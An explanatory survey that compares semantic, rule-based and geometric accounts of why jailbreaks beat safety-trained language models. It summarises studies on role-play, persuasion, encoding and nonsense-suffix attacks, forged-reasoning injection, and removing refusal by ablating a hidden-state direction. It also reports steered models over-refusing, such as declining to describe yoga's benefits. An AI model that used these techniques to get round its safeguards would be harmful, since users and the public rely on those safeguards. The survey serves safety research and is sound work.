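# Geometric and trajectory accounts of language-model jailbreaks, compared with semantic and rule-based accounts

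## What a jailbreak is and what has to be explained

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to give harmful help it would refuse if asked plainly. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in small pieces, predicting each piece from everything before it. Developers train them to refuse some requests, but the training sometimes fails. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks that disguise the wording of a request drew harmful content from all seven models it covers, at least some of the time.

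Researchers disagree about why jailbreaks work, and partly about what would count as an explanation. Some study what the prompt means and which learned rules it gets around. Others study the numbers the model computes while processing the prompt, and how the prompt moves them, including where they end up and the path they take.

### Safety training and refusal

A developer first trains a model to predict text from a very large collection of writing, which does not teach it to decline requests. Safety training comes afterwards, and *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) lists the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Direct preference optimisation uses the same kind of comparisons with a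 simpler training procedure. The resulting model answers most requests and refuses some. A refusal is text, such as "I cannot help with that", and comes from the same computation that produces the model's other answers.

Models make errors in both directions when deciding which requests to refuse. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A model that refuses this request is over-refusing. A jailbreak is a deliberate attempt to cause the opposite error, in which the model answers a request it should refuse.

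Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define a jailbreak formally in *SoK*. An attacker takes a harmful request *P* that the model would normally refuse, applies a transformation *T*, and submits *T*(*P*). The attack succeeds if a judge, shown the reply and *P*, finds that the reply fulfills *P*. The judge does not see *T*(*P*), because the transformation may have changed the wording too much for a fair comparison. Under this definition, a model that goes along with a fictional framing but writes nothing usable has not been jailbroken.

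The main kinds of attack are these:

- Assumed role: the prompt asks the model to speak as a character, such as a criminal or an AI without restrictions.
- Fiction: the request sits inside a story, a joke or an imagined scenario.
- Persuasion: the prompt argues, flatters, cites an authority or claims that time is short.
- Unusual format: the request turns into a task of another sort, such as writing code or solving a mathematics problem.
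- Encoded text: misspellings, swapped characters or a cipher change the surface while the content stays recoverable.
- Nonsense suffix: an algorithm searches for a string, often meaningless to a human reader, that makes refusal less likely when it follows the request.
- Gradual conversation: several harmless-looking turns lead up to the harmful one.

Attackers often combine jailbreak techniques. Their variety makes it hard to find a single explanation, since a story changes the apparent purpose of a request, while a nonsense suffix has no readable meaning.

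### Hidden states and three kinds of path

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list it holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. In the type of network that nearly all current language models use, the transformer, each layer adds something to the list and leaves the rest in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, leaving out some rescaling, as

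$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the state within that layer after the attention term is added. The attention term brings in information from other tokens. The second term, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then transforms each token's $h'_\ell$ separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final state into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

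Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only hidden states at or after the end of a request can reflect all of it. Chat systems place a few fixed marker tokens there. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, point out that these tokens are the same for every prompt but their hidden states differ. This makes them a convenient place to compare prompts, because any difference between the states comes from the preceding text.

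The "path" of hidden states can mean one of three things. A path across layers follows one token through the model. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, jailbreak prompts start near plainly malicious prompts in the early layers and move among harmless ones in later layers. A path across generated tokens follows the states as the answer gets longer. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports movement in the opposite direction. At the end of the prompt the state often lies among harmless ones, and it drifts towards the harmful region as the model writes. The drift began after more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B and almost immediately in Vicuna-7B, both small models from 2023. Finally, a path can run across the turns of a conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) studies a gradual attack called Crescendo and finds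 that by the last turn, the hidden states for the harmful answer lie closer to those for harmless text than to those for harmful text.

The layer result and the token result are compatible because they measure different things. The token result and the Crescendo result are harder to reconcile, because both concern the states of harmful answers but place those answers in opposite regions. The two groups used different attacks and built their reference regions differently, so it is too early to conclude much from the conflict.

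### The measurements, with numbers

Suppose a hidden state contained only two numbers, instead of the thousands in a real one. A researcher records the state at the end of the prompt for each of six requests. The model refuses the three harmful requests and answers the three harmless ones.

| Request | Hidden state | Score along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| A, harmful | (7, 1) | 5.0 |
| B, harmful | (2, 8) | 7.6 |
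| C, harmful | (3, 6) | 6.6 |
| D, harmless | (5, 3) | 5.4 |
| E, harmless | (−1, 1) | 0.2 |
| F, harmless | (−1, −1) | −1.4 |

The harmful states average (4, 5) and the harmless ones (1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the difference in means, (3, 4), which researchers treat as a direction. Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0.8). Each score in the table is the state's position along this direction. For A, the score is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5.

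Cosine similarity compares where a state points and ignores its length. It is 1 for two arrows pointing the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Request B's state has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the direction. Suppose a user puts request B inside a story, its state moves to (3, 0), and the model answers. The cosine similarity falls to 0.6, and the score falls from 7.6 to 1.8.

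A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from hidden states. The simplest one here is a cut-off on the score, say at 4. It flags A, B and C, but also D, which might be the shop owner's question. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags, is one in three. AUROC, which does not depend on a cut-off, is the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table has nine such pairs, and the harmful input scores higher in eight of them (A scores below D), so the AUROC is 0.89. The story version of B would fall below the cut-off and not be flagged, but neither figure reflects this because the sample contains no jailbreaks.

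A probe only reads. Steering and ablation change the state while the model runs:

$$\text{steering: } \tilde h = h + \alpha v \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } \tilde h = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

In these formulas, $v$ is the direction, $\hat v$ is the same direction scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Steering the story version of B by the full (3, 4) moves it to (6, 4), with a score of 6.8, well inside the range where the model refused. Ablating A removes its component along the direction and leaves (4, −3), with a score of 0. If the model then refuses the story version of B and answers A, the direction plays some part in producing refusals.

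It is still unclear what the direction represents. The model refused every harmful request in the table and answered every harmless one, so the direction could be a harmfulness direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones, or a refusal direction, which separates refusals from answers. Telling them apart requires requests for which harmfulness and refusal don't coincide, such as harmful requests that the model answers.

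The remaining measure, attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. Its accuracy depends on the judge that scores the answers. Liu and colleagues count a success when another model, GPT-4o, gives the reply a score of 5. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, the ranking of the seven models depended on how success was measured. Xu and colleagues note that two attacks with similar rates may exploit quite different weaknesses, so we can't use success rates alone to choose between explanations. False positive rates also need careful interpretation. Zhang and colleagues set each detector's cut-off so that it flags 5% of harmless prompts. This is a common way to compare detectors fairly, but at that setting a service with a million harmless requests a day would wrongly flag 50,000 of them.

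### Four accounts of the same event

The accounts differ on why the story version of request B works. On the semantic account, it works because the story changes what the request means to the model, or the role and context in which the model reads it. On the rule-based account, it works because the prompt makes learned rules conflict, such as following instructions and avoiding harm, or takes a form that the rules don't cover. On the geometric account, it works because the prompt moves the hidden state out of the region, or away from the direction, that produces refusal. The trajectory account extends the geometric one by treating the path of hidden states across layers, tokens or turns as important, along with the individual states.

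These accounts can be compatible. A model computes its hidden states from the text, so any change a story makes to the meaning must also change those states, and a geometric account that claims only this cannot be wrong. It becomes substantive when it names a region or direction in advance and uses it to predict behaviour, ideally in cases where the meaning stays the same and the state changes, or the reverse. The trajectory account needs more support. Kelly argues in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models* that the path should be its own level of explanation, with thresholds and a dependence on earlier steps, but concedes that nobody has yet established this by experiment.

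### What an explanation has to do

A good explanation of jailbreaks should predict which inputs will succeed, including kinds of attack that its author had not seen. Changing the supposed cause while holding everything else fixed should change the outcome. The explanation should also suggest a remedy, preferably one that still works against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

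Kumar and Ahuja set a stricter standard, which is to find the smallest set of causes that explains why one particular jailbreak succeeded. Their method compares the model's hidden states on a jailbreak with those on the plain request behind it, then copies small pieces of the plain request's states into the jailbreak's, one at a time, until the model refuses. On a Llama chat model this took six changes on average, while earlier methods generally failed even after twenty. The test is demanding, but restoring refusal is slightly different from undoing what the jailbreak did, because a change can make the model refuse without reversing the jailbreak's effect.

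Much of the literature offers weaker evidence, showing only that some internal measurement correlates with jailbreak success. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how such a correlation can fail to identify a cause. The researchers traced chains of influence inside Llama-2-7B for 30 pairs of prompts, one harmless and one an attack, and measured how much the strongest chains changed between the two. The change correlated with success (r = 0.461, p = 0.010). But only four attacks succeeded, and switching off the three leading internal features in those cases never made the model refuse. The prompts in each pair also differed in topic, with a question about cooking paired with one about explosives, so part of the change may reflect the topic rather than the jailbreak.

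A correlation like this can arise even if the measured property does not help cause the jailbreak. Jailbreak prompts tend to be long and oddly written, and a probe may be detecting that. The hidden state may carry information that no later layer uses. Or the measurement may reflect processing elsewhere in the model that has already determined that it will answer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that a successful probe shows that a property can be read from the hidden states, but not whether the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even though it varied at random and was irrelevant to the model's task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that hidden states have so many dimensions that chance patterns are easy to find.

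Interventions can test whether a change in the hidden states causes a change in refusal, and the more convincing ones try both to restore refusal and to weaken it. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) does both. One intervention adds back to the hidden states of a role-play prompt what the role-play had removed, to see whether refusal returns. The other removes the corresponding direction from the hidden states of a plain harmful request, to see whether refusal weakens. The prompt stays fixed in each test, so any change in behaviour has to come from the edit.

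Even so, the results of an intervention can be misleading. Barez and colleagues warn that steering may disturb several features at once, and that an ablation may have no effect only because the model carries the same information elsewhere. Kumar and Ahuja note that steering too strongly can also make the model produce nonsense. A steering result therefore means little until someone has checked that the model still answers harmless requests sensibly under the same edit.

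## The case that jailbreaks work through meaning and rules

We can explain a jailbreak without looking inside the model. The prompt is text, and developers chose the training that determines how the model responds to text. People who hold the semantic or the rule-based account think the failure is usually unsurprising once we know what the developers trained the model to do and what the user asked it to do in the prompt.

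In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave the rule-based account its usual form. They attributed jailbreaks to two failures of safety training, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

### Competing objectives

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These aims are compatible on most requests, but they conflict when an attacker writes a prompt that the model can refuse only by continuing the text implausibly or following instructions poorly.

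Wei and colleagues illustrate this with an attack that asks the model to begin its reply with a phrase of agreement. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises refusing harmless instructions, so the model tends to write the phrase. A refusal rarely follows such a phrase in ordinary text, so an answer becomes the most plausible continuation. A related attack forbids the model from using the normal wording of a refusal.

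Both attacks had a control. With the phrase of agreement, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, gave harmful answers to 7 of 32 requests (22%), compared with 2 (6%) when a plain greeting replaced the phrase. It gave harmful answers to 8 requests (25%) when the prompt forbade the wording of refusals, and to none when those rules were reversed to encourage apology. With so few requests, the first comparison is suggestive at best. The second is better evidence that the content of the instruction matters.

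Why would a model ever let another aim outweigh safety? Wei and colleagues point to what the training optimises. Their example is InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 built on. In simplified form, training looks for a model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(z)]$$

The first term rewards answers $y$ to prompts $x$ that people would rate highly. The second penalises the model for behaving differently from $\pi_0$, the model before this stage of training. The third rewards it for predicting ordinary text $z$, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weights. Safety enters only through the ratings, which also reflect helpfulness, and the other two terms pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour. Wei and colleagues did not expect scale to remove the problem, because training a larger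 model on the same objective involves the same trade-off. They thought a full solution might require bringing human values into the original training.

### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model therefore learns abilities that no safety example involves, and a request written in a form that only pretraining covered can use those abilities without triggering a refusal.

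The clearest case in *Jailbroken* involves Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the three models tested, mostly could not read it. Of its replies to encoded requests, 91% were unclear and 3% were harmful. The two stronger models could read Base64 and were more vulnerable. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the encoded requests, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to 38%. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be about as capable as the model they protect, since a filter can't flag a message it can't decode.

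*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) develops this idea by sorting attacks according to the domains of language that training covered. It also acknowledges that researchers still have a limited understanding of why safeguards fail under particular attacks.

### How well the 2023 evidence supports the two failures

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on GPT-4 and Claude, including a control that sent the request unchanged. They used 32 requests from the developers' own safety testing, which the developers had therefore had a chance to train against. Combinations of simple attacks did best, succeeding on 94% of requests with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude, and for every request at least one attack worked on each model. The researchers then ran the three leading attacks on 317 more requests that they had not seen while designing the attacks. At least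 one of the three worked on 96% of these requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

These figures are historical, because all three models are long out of date. They also count any on-topic answer as a success, accurate or not, so the rates would probably be lower under the stricter definition of Xu and colleagues, which requires the reply to fulfil the original request.

A bigger difficulty is that Wei and colleagues could not see the training data, so they inferred that safety training had left out encoded text because attacks using it worked. Anyone can explain a successful attack afterwards by saying that training didn't cover it. To test the rule-based account, researchers have to name the uncovered form, or the conflict, before anyone tries the attack. Wei and colleagues went some way towards this by using the two failures to design new attacks. On the larger set of requests, their best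 attack succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4, compared with 86% for the leading prompt from a jailbreak-sharing site. On Claude, the figures were 87% and 0%.

The boundary between the rule-based and semantic accounts is also somewhat unclear. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classes a claim that the request is "for educational purposes" as competing objectives, on the grounds that it strengthens the objective of being helpful. But the claim could just as well change what the request means. For example, a question about poisons means something different when it comes from a toxicology teacher than when it has no context.

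### A surprise party

Suppose an assistant manages a calendar for a group of friends, and its instructions include a rule not to reveal the surprise party for Dana. Dana asks whether her friends have plans for Saturday, and the assistant replies that it can't discuss that.

Dana then asks for a short story about a woman whose friends arrange something for her that weekend, with details from the calendar to make it realistic. The assistant writes the story and includes the party, the time, and the restaurant. On the semantic account, the assistant took the message as a request for fiction and understood the rule to be about telling Dana things. On the rule-based account, the assistant had learned the rule from examples of direct questions, which did not cover stories.

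Next, Dana asks for a complete summary of the week and says that leaving anything out would be a serious error. She doesn't disguise the request. The assistant has been told to be complete and to keep quiet about the party, and it can't do both. If it lists the party, the natural explanation is competing objectives. A defender of the semantic account could say that the demand for completeness changed how the assistant understood its task, but this seems strained.

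The two accounts also imply different fixes. If the assistant failed to understand that a story can reveal a secret, telling it so should stop the leak. That would do little for the calendar summary, where the assistant needs to be told which instruction takes priority. If the assistant writes the story even though it agrees, when asked separately, that the story reveals the party, then misunderstanding didn't cause the leak.

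### Characters and speakers

The semantic account is most developed for role-play. A language model learns from text by and about a huge number of people and characters, and it can write in the voice of any of them. Later training teaches it to play one character, a helpful and harmless assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) argue that this training ties the model only loosely to that character. On this view, a persona jailbreak gets the model to write as a different character who would give a harmful answer, without changing the assistant's own judgement.

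Persona prompts can make harmful answers much more common. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write such prompts, and GPT-4's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.23% to 42.5%. Lu and colleagues tested 1,100 pairs of persona and question, from a dataset that came out of that work, on three newer models with public weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Between 65.3% and 88.5% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone.

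Another of their experiments tests whether the content of the role matters. They gave Qwen 3 32B one of 275 roles and an innocent question, followed by a harmful question in the next turn. They used a direction in the hidden states to measure how far each role had moved the model from its usual assistant character. Distance predicted harmful answers moderately well, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, and the model gave harmful answers more often as the demon. We'd expect this if the model is predicting what such a character would do. The difference is hard to explain with a geometric account that relies on this one direction, though a richer geometric account could presumably distinguish the two roles.

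A role can also mean who the model thinks is speaking. Chat systems label text as coming from the developer, the user, the model itself or an outside tool such as a web page, and these labels are meant to determine how much authority the text has. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify the speaker mostly from the text's style and largely ignore the label. They put text that imitated a model's private reasoning into user messages and tested six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests. According to OpenAI's documentation, standard jailbreaks worked on these models at most 4% of the time. The imitation worked more than 80% of the time on three of the models and 17% to 52% of the time on the other three, all GPT-5 models.

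The fake reasoning apparently didn't need to persuade the models, because absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). Putting the same argument in a different style cut success from 61% to 10%. So the meaning that mattered here was who seemed to be speaking, which the models inferred from surface features. A critic could fairly object that this stretches "meaning" to include tone. Ye and colleagues also trained probes to measure how strongly a model's hidden states marked the planted text as its own reasoning. The attack worked 9% of the time where this signal was weakest and 90% where it was strongest, so the result also gives some support to the geometric account.

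### Persuasion

Persuasion is a clearer case for the semantic account because a persuasive prompt needs no odd format, invented character or forged speaker. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science, grouped them into 13 strategies, and trained a model to rewrite harmful requests with each technique. GPT-3.5 refused all 42 plain requests. They then sent it 33,600 persuasive versions. Appeals to logic and to authority were among the most effective, with success rates above 60% for some kinds of harm, while threats were relatively ineffective.

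A second study used 50 requests and allowed up to ten passes through all 40 techniques for each one. A request counted as a success if any of up to 400 prompts worked. By that measure, the attack succeeded on at least 92% of requests for each of Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Rewriting a request can also change what it asks for. One published example asks only for a high-level description, which a model might reasonably be more willing to give. The study therefore shows that polite, readable prompts could defeat these models, but not how much of the effect was due to persuasion.

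Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, paired each persuasive prompt with a control that made the same request in a similar tone and context. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to write out their reasoning before answering. The requests concerned six regulated substances. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in total. Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

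| Principle | What the persuasive prompt adds | Control | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model has already answered an easier, related request | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | The person asking is family | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | Other people commonly ask this | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | The person asking is a famous expert | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | Time is short | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | The user offers praise | 19% | 26% |
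| Reciprocity | The user has done a favour | 24% | 31% |

The researchers deliberately chose substances on which the models neither always refused nor always complied, so the 35.3% is not an estimate of how often these models help with such requests in general. In the commitment pair, the published example of a control is only a question, while the persuasive version includes a whole earlier exchange, so the two differ in much more than commitment. Without that pair, the average rise is about 12 percentage points, which is still substantial for such small changes of wording. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that in one test with Claude Haiku 4.5, compliance rose from 6% to 66% when the person asking was a sister rather than a stranger.

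Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why this works. They think the most likely explanation is that models learn from human text in which people defer to experts, honour commitments and favour relatives, and that training on human feedback then rewards agreeable behaviour. The models sometimes identified the tactic, such as flattery, in their written reasoning. In the team's earlier study of GPT-4o mini the rise was larger, from 33.4% to 72.1%, but that model did not reason before answering and the request was milder, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much models have improved.

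Other recent work also supports this account. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026), Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues had one frontier model play a user and argue with another over five turns. The second model would refuse a direct request for an essay denying the Holocaust or the safety of vaccines, but the first could talk it into writing one, even when both were copies of the same model. Success with such essays does not guarantee success with technical instructions, which are a different sort of harm. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), reasoning models that acted as attackers also relied on gradual escalation and on educational or hypothetical framing. This is some evidence that persuasion is effective, though a language model asked to attack through conversation was likely to produce readable arguments anyway.

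Persuasion still works on models from late 2025 and 2026, at least on the smaller ones that Meincke and colleagues tested. Older role-play prompts have done less well. They still work on the open models in *The Assistant Axis*, but OpenAI reports low success rates for standard jailbreaks, which suggests that developers can train against familiar ones.

Models may respond to an argument's vocabulary rather than to the argument itself. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) traces the effect of persuasive text to a small number of attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. Some of these heads respond to persuasive keywords, and others then copy the wrong answer. If jailbreaks work similarly, the semantic account would be right that persuasive language causes them but would overstate how much the model interprets that language. However, the experiments used factual multiple-choice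 questions, and refusals may not depend on the same heads.

### What these accounts predict

Together the semantic and rule-based accounts make four predictions:

- Attacks fall into groups by meaning, and those in a group tend to succeed or fail together.
- Training a model on a new form of attack closes that form and leaves others open.
- Adding a conflict between instructions raises success.
- A person who reads the prompt can see why it works.

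Researchers group attacks by meaning. Giarrusso and colleagues reduce the persuasion techniques relevant to jailbreaks to six categories, such as appeals to authority and urgency. But people drew up these categories by reading the prompts, so they are little evidence of how the model works. It would be better evidence if attacks in the same category succeeded together, but Zeng and colleagues found mixed results. Logical appeals worked well for getting unauthorised legal advice and less well for getting political campaign material, while negative emotional appeals showed the opposite pattern. Their defences against persuasion also reduced the success of quite different attacks, which would be surprising if the groups were sharply separate.

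The prediction about coverage has better support. In 2023, three popular role-play prompts worked on 50% to 75% of requests with GPT-4 and on at most 9% with Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues cite signs that Anthropic had trained Claude against harmful role play. Claude refused even a harmless request inside these prompts, so it seems to have learned to reject the role-play format itself. Encoded text and combined attacks still worked on Claude. Ye and colleagues found that much newer models also resisted known jailbreaks but failed against an unfamiliar one. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* extends the prediction to pairs of attacks, which may succeed together even when a model resists each one separately, because safety training never covered the combination.

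The Claude models that Zeng and colleagues tested are a partial exception. Persuasion never worked on them in three trials per request, and none of four other attack methods succeeded more than 4% of the time. Either Anthropic had trained them on a great many forms, or they had learned something more general. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training may explain this resistance, but did not test this. However, the request that came from a sister still worked on Claude Haiku 4.5.

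Comparing languages is another way to check the coverage explanation. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tests six persuasion techniques in Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Punjabi, on requests involving physical harm. The average success rates were 46.8% for Llama-3.3-70B and 46.1% for GPT-4o-mini, both 2024 models. If safety training covered some languages better than others, we might expect both models to be weak in the same languages. GPT-4o-mini was most resistant in Hindi (34.8%) and much less so in Punjabi (52.2%), while Llama was most resistant in Punjabi (39.4%). Perhaps the two companies covered different languages, but without the training data this is another explanation after the fact.

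The best evidence that jailbreaks work through conflicts between instructions is still the pair of controls in *Jailbroken*, though their numbers are small. In the combined attacks, success on GPT-4 rose from 56% to 69% and then 94% as the researchers added components. Those components included unfamiliar formats as well as conflicting instructions, so the rise doesn't show which of them made the attacks more successful.

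The prediction that a reader can see why an attack works is the weakest. It fits the examples of the sister and the stranger, but fits poorly with the fake reasoning of Ye and colleagues. A reader would naturally attribute that attack's success to its argument and would be wrong, because a ridiculous argument worked just as well. Meincke and colleagues also warn that the size of each effect depended heavily on the exact wording, so their results don't rank the principles. A reader who finds a prompt persuasive still needs a controlled comparison to check whether that is why it works.

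### Attacks with no readable meaning

The hardest case for the view that jailbreaks work through meaning and rules is the nonsense suffix found by a search algorithm. It contains no story, argument or discernible instruction, and a person reading it can't tell why it works.

Defenders of this view can reply that a string people can't read may still act on the model as an instruction or a format cue. Base64 shows that this is possible in principle, since GPT-4 can decode requests that look like gibberish to most people. An unreadable suffix might have the same effect as an explicit demand that the model open with an agreeable phrase. If so, it would be another case of competing objectives.

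Mismatched generalisation is a less convincing reply. Safety training probably didn't include the strings that attackers find by search, but the same is true of almost any random string, and attackers would not need to search if any random string worked. Something about the particular string must matter, and lack of coverage doesn't explain what.

Evidence on transfer between models is hard to interpret. When Zeng and colleagues ran a well-known suffix attack as a comparison, it succeeded on 16% of requests with Llama 2, for which the algorithm had optimised the strings, on 86% with GPT-3.5 and on none with GPT-4. The success on GPT-3.5 suggests that the strings exploit something models share, perhaps a cue they all learned from similar text. GPT-4 may not respond to that cue, or, as Zeng and colleagues suspect, OpenAI may have already added protections against the attack.

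The reply is still a conjecture. To support it, researchers would have to identify how the model interprets a given suffix, write a readable instruction with the same meaning, and show that the suffix and the instruction have the same effect on refusal and on the model's hidden states. The comparison of hidden states is needed because two prompts could produce the same answer for different reasons.

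## The case that refusal is a direction or region inside the model

A nonsense suffix changes the model's hidden states in ways that researchers can measure, and the geometric account starts from such measurements. In the simplest, static version of this account, the hidden state at one moment, usually the end of the prompt, determines whether the model refuses. The prompt's wording affects refusal only through that state, regardless of how the model reached it.

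The best-known evidence is from 2024, when *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues) reported that changing hidden states along one direction could switch refusal off or on. The researchers tested 13 chat models with public weights, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. These models are now old, and the researchers warned that the result might not extend to the best commercial models.

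### Finding the direction

For each model, Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions from collections used in safety testing and 128 harmless ones from a set of everyday instructions. They recorded the hidden states at the marker tokens after each instruction. For every combination of layer and marker position, they subtracted the mean harmless state from the mean harmful state to get a candidate direction.

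The researchers used 32 more instructions of each kind to choose between the candidates. They looked for a candidate that stopped refusals when they removed it, produced refusals when they added it, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour as little as possible.

The difference in means alone would only give a direction along which harmful and harmless prompts differ. The selection step ties the chosen direction to refusal, so we should expect that direction to control refusal on the prompts used to select it. The interesting findings are that such a direction exists in every model tested and that it still works on new prompts.

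### Removing and adding the direction

To test whether the direction causes refusal, the researchers ablated it by subtracting the part of each hidden state that lies along it, using the projection formula given earlier.

Request B from the earlier example has the state (2, 8) and a score of 7.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The part of the state along that direction is 7.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.56, 6.08). Subtracting it leaves (−2.56, 1.92), which has a score of 0. The subtraction doesn't change the part of the state at right angles to the direction.

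Arditi and colleagues applied this ablation at every layer and every token, because a later layer could otherwise put the component back. They also ran the opposite test, adding the full difference in means to the states of harmless requests, only at the layer it came from. In the example, adding (3, 4) to the state of harmless request E moves it from (−1, 1) to (2, 5) and raises its score from 0.2 to 5.2, slightly above that of harmful request A.

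The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. With the direction ablated, they mostly stopped refusing and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse ordinary requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The researchers also checked whether ablation damaged the models' other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Many of its questions concern misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

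A further result suggests that "a single direction" is too strong a description. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, ablating this direction led Llama-2 7B to give harmful answers 79.9% of the time without its default system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message, but only 22.6% of the time with it. For Llama-2 70B, adding the prompt reduced the rate from 62.9% to 4.4%. The Qwen models showed no such drop. In Llama 2, then, the system prompt activates something other than this direction that can keep answers safe.

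The finding seems to extend beyond transformers. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) took a refusal direction from Mamba, which has no attention mechanism, and mapped it into the transformer Mistral. Removing the mapped direction gave an attack success rate of 60.0%, compared with 27.0% for a random control direction.

### What a nonsense suffix does to the direction

Arditi and colleagues studied a nonsense suffix that reliably stopped Qwen 1.8B from refusing. They ran each of 128 harmful instructions through the model unchanged, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. The random string controlled for the effect of adding any text.

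At the last token, the hidden states for the unchanged instructions aligned strongly with the refusal direction, and adding the random string did not change this. Adding the effective suffix reduced the alignment to about the level of harmless instructions.

The researchers also traced part of this effect to the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the instruction, which contains the harmful content. When the suffix was added, they attended more to it and less to the instruction, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell.

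This helps explain why the suffix works when a random string doesn't, which the rule-based account left open. The model may still process the suffix as a kind of instruction, since an instruction could also divert attention. The study examined only one suffix on one small model.

### Successful attacks and the region of harmless prompts

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, asked why some jailbreak attempts succeed and others fail. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts of similar length and format, so that harmfulness would be the main difference between the groups. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the model's hidden states and kept the top two directions. In Llama-2-7B, these two directions accounted for half of the variation in the hidden states. Differences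 between the harmful and harmless groups made up 86% of the variation along these two directions.

If $c_r$ is the centre of the harmful group and $c_a$ the centre of the harmless group, their acceptance direction is

$$e_a = \frac{c_a - c_r}{\lVert c_a - c_r \rVert}$$

The direction points from harmful to harmless, the reverse of the one Arditi and colleagues used. The researchers ran three kinds of attack on 100 harmful requests and measured how far the resulting prompts lay from the harmless centre along this direction. The first attack searched for a nonsense suffix, the second used a genetic algorithm to repeatedly vary and select readable prompts, and the third used another language model to rewrite the request.

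| Model | Plain request | Suffix search: failed / succeeded | Genetic search: failed / succeeded | Model rewriting: failed / succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
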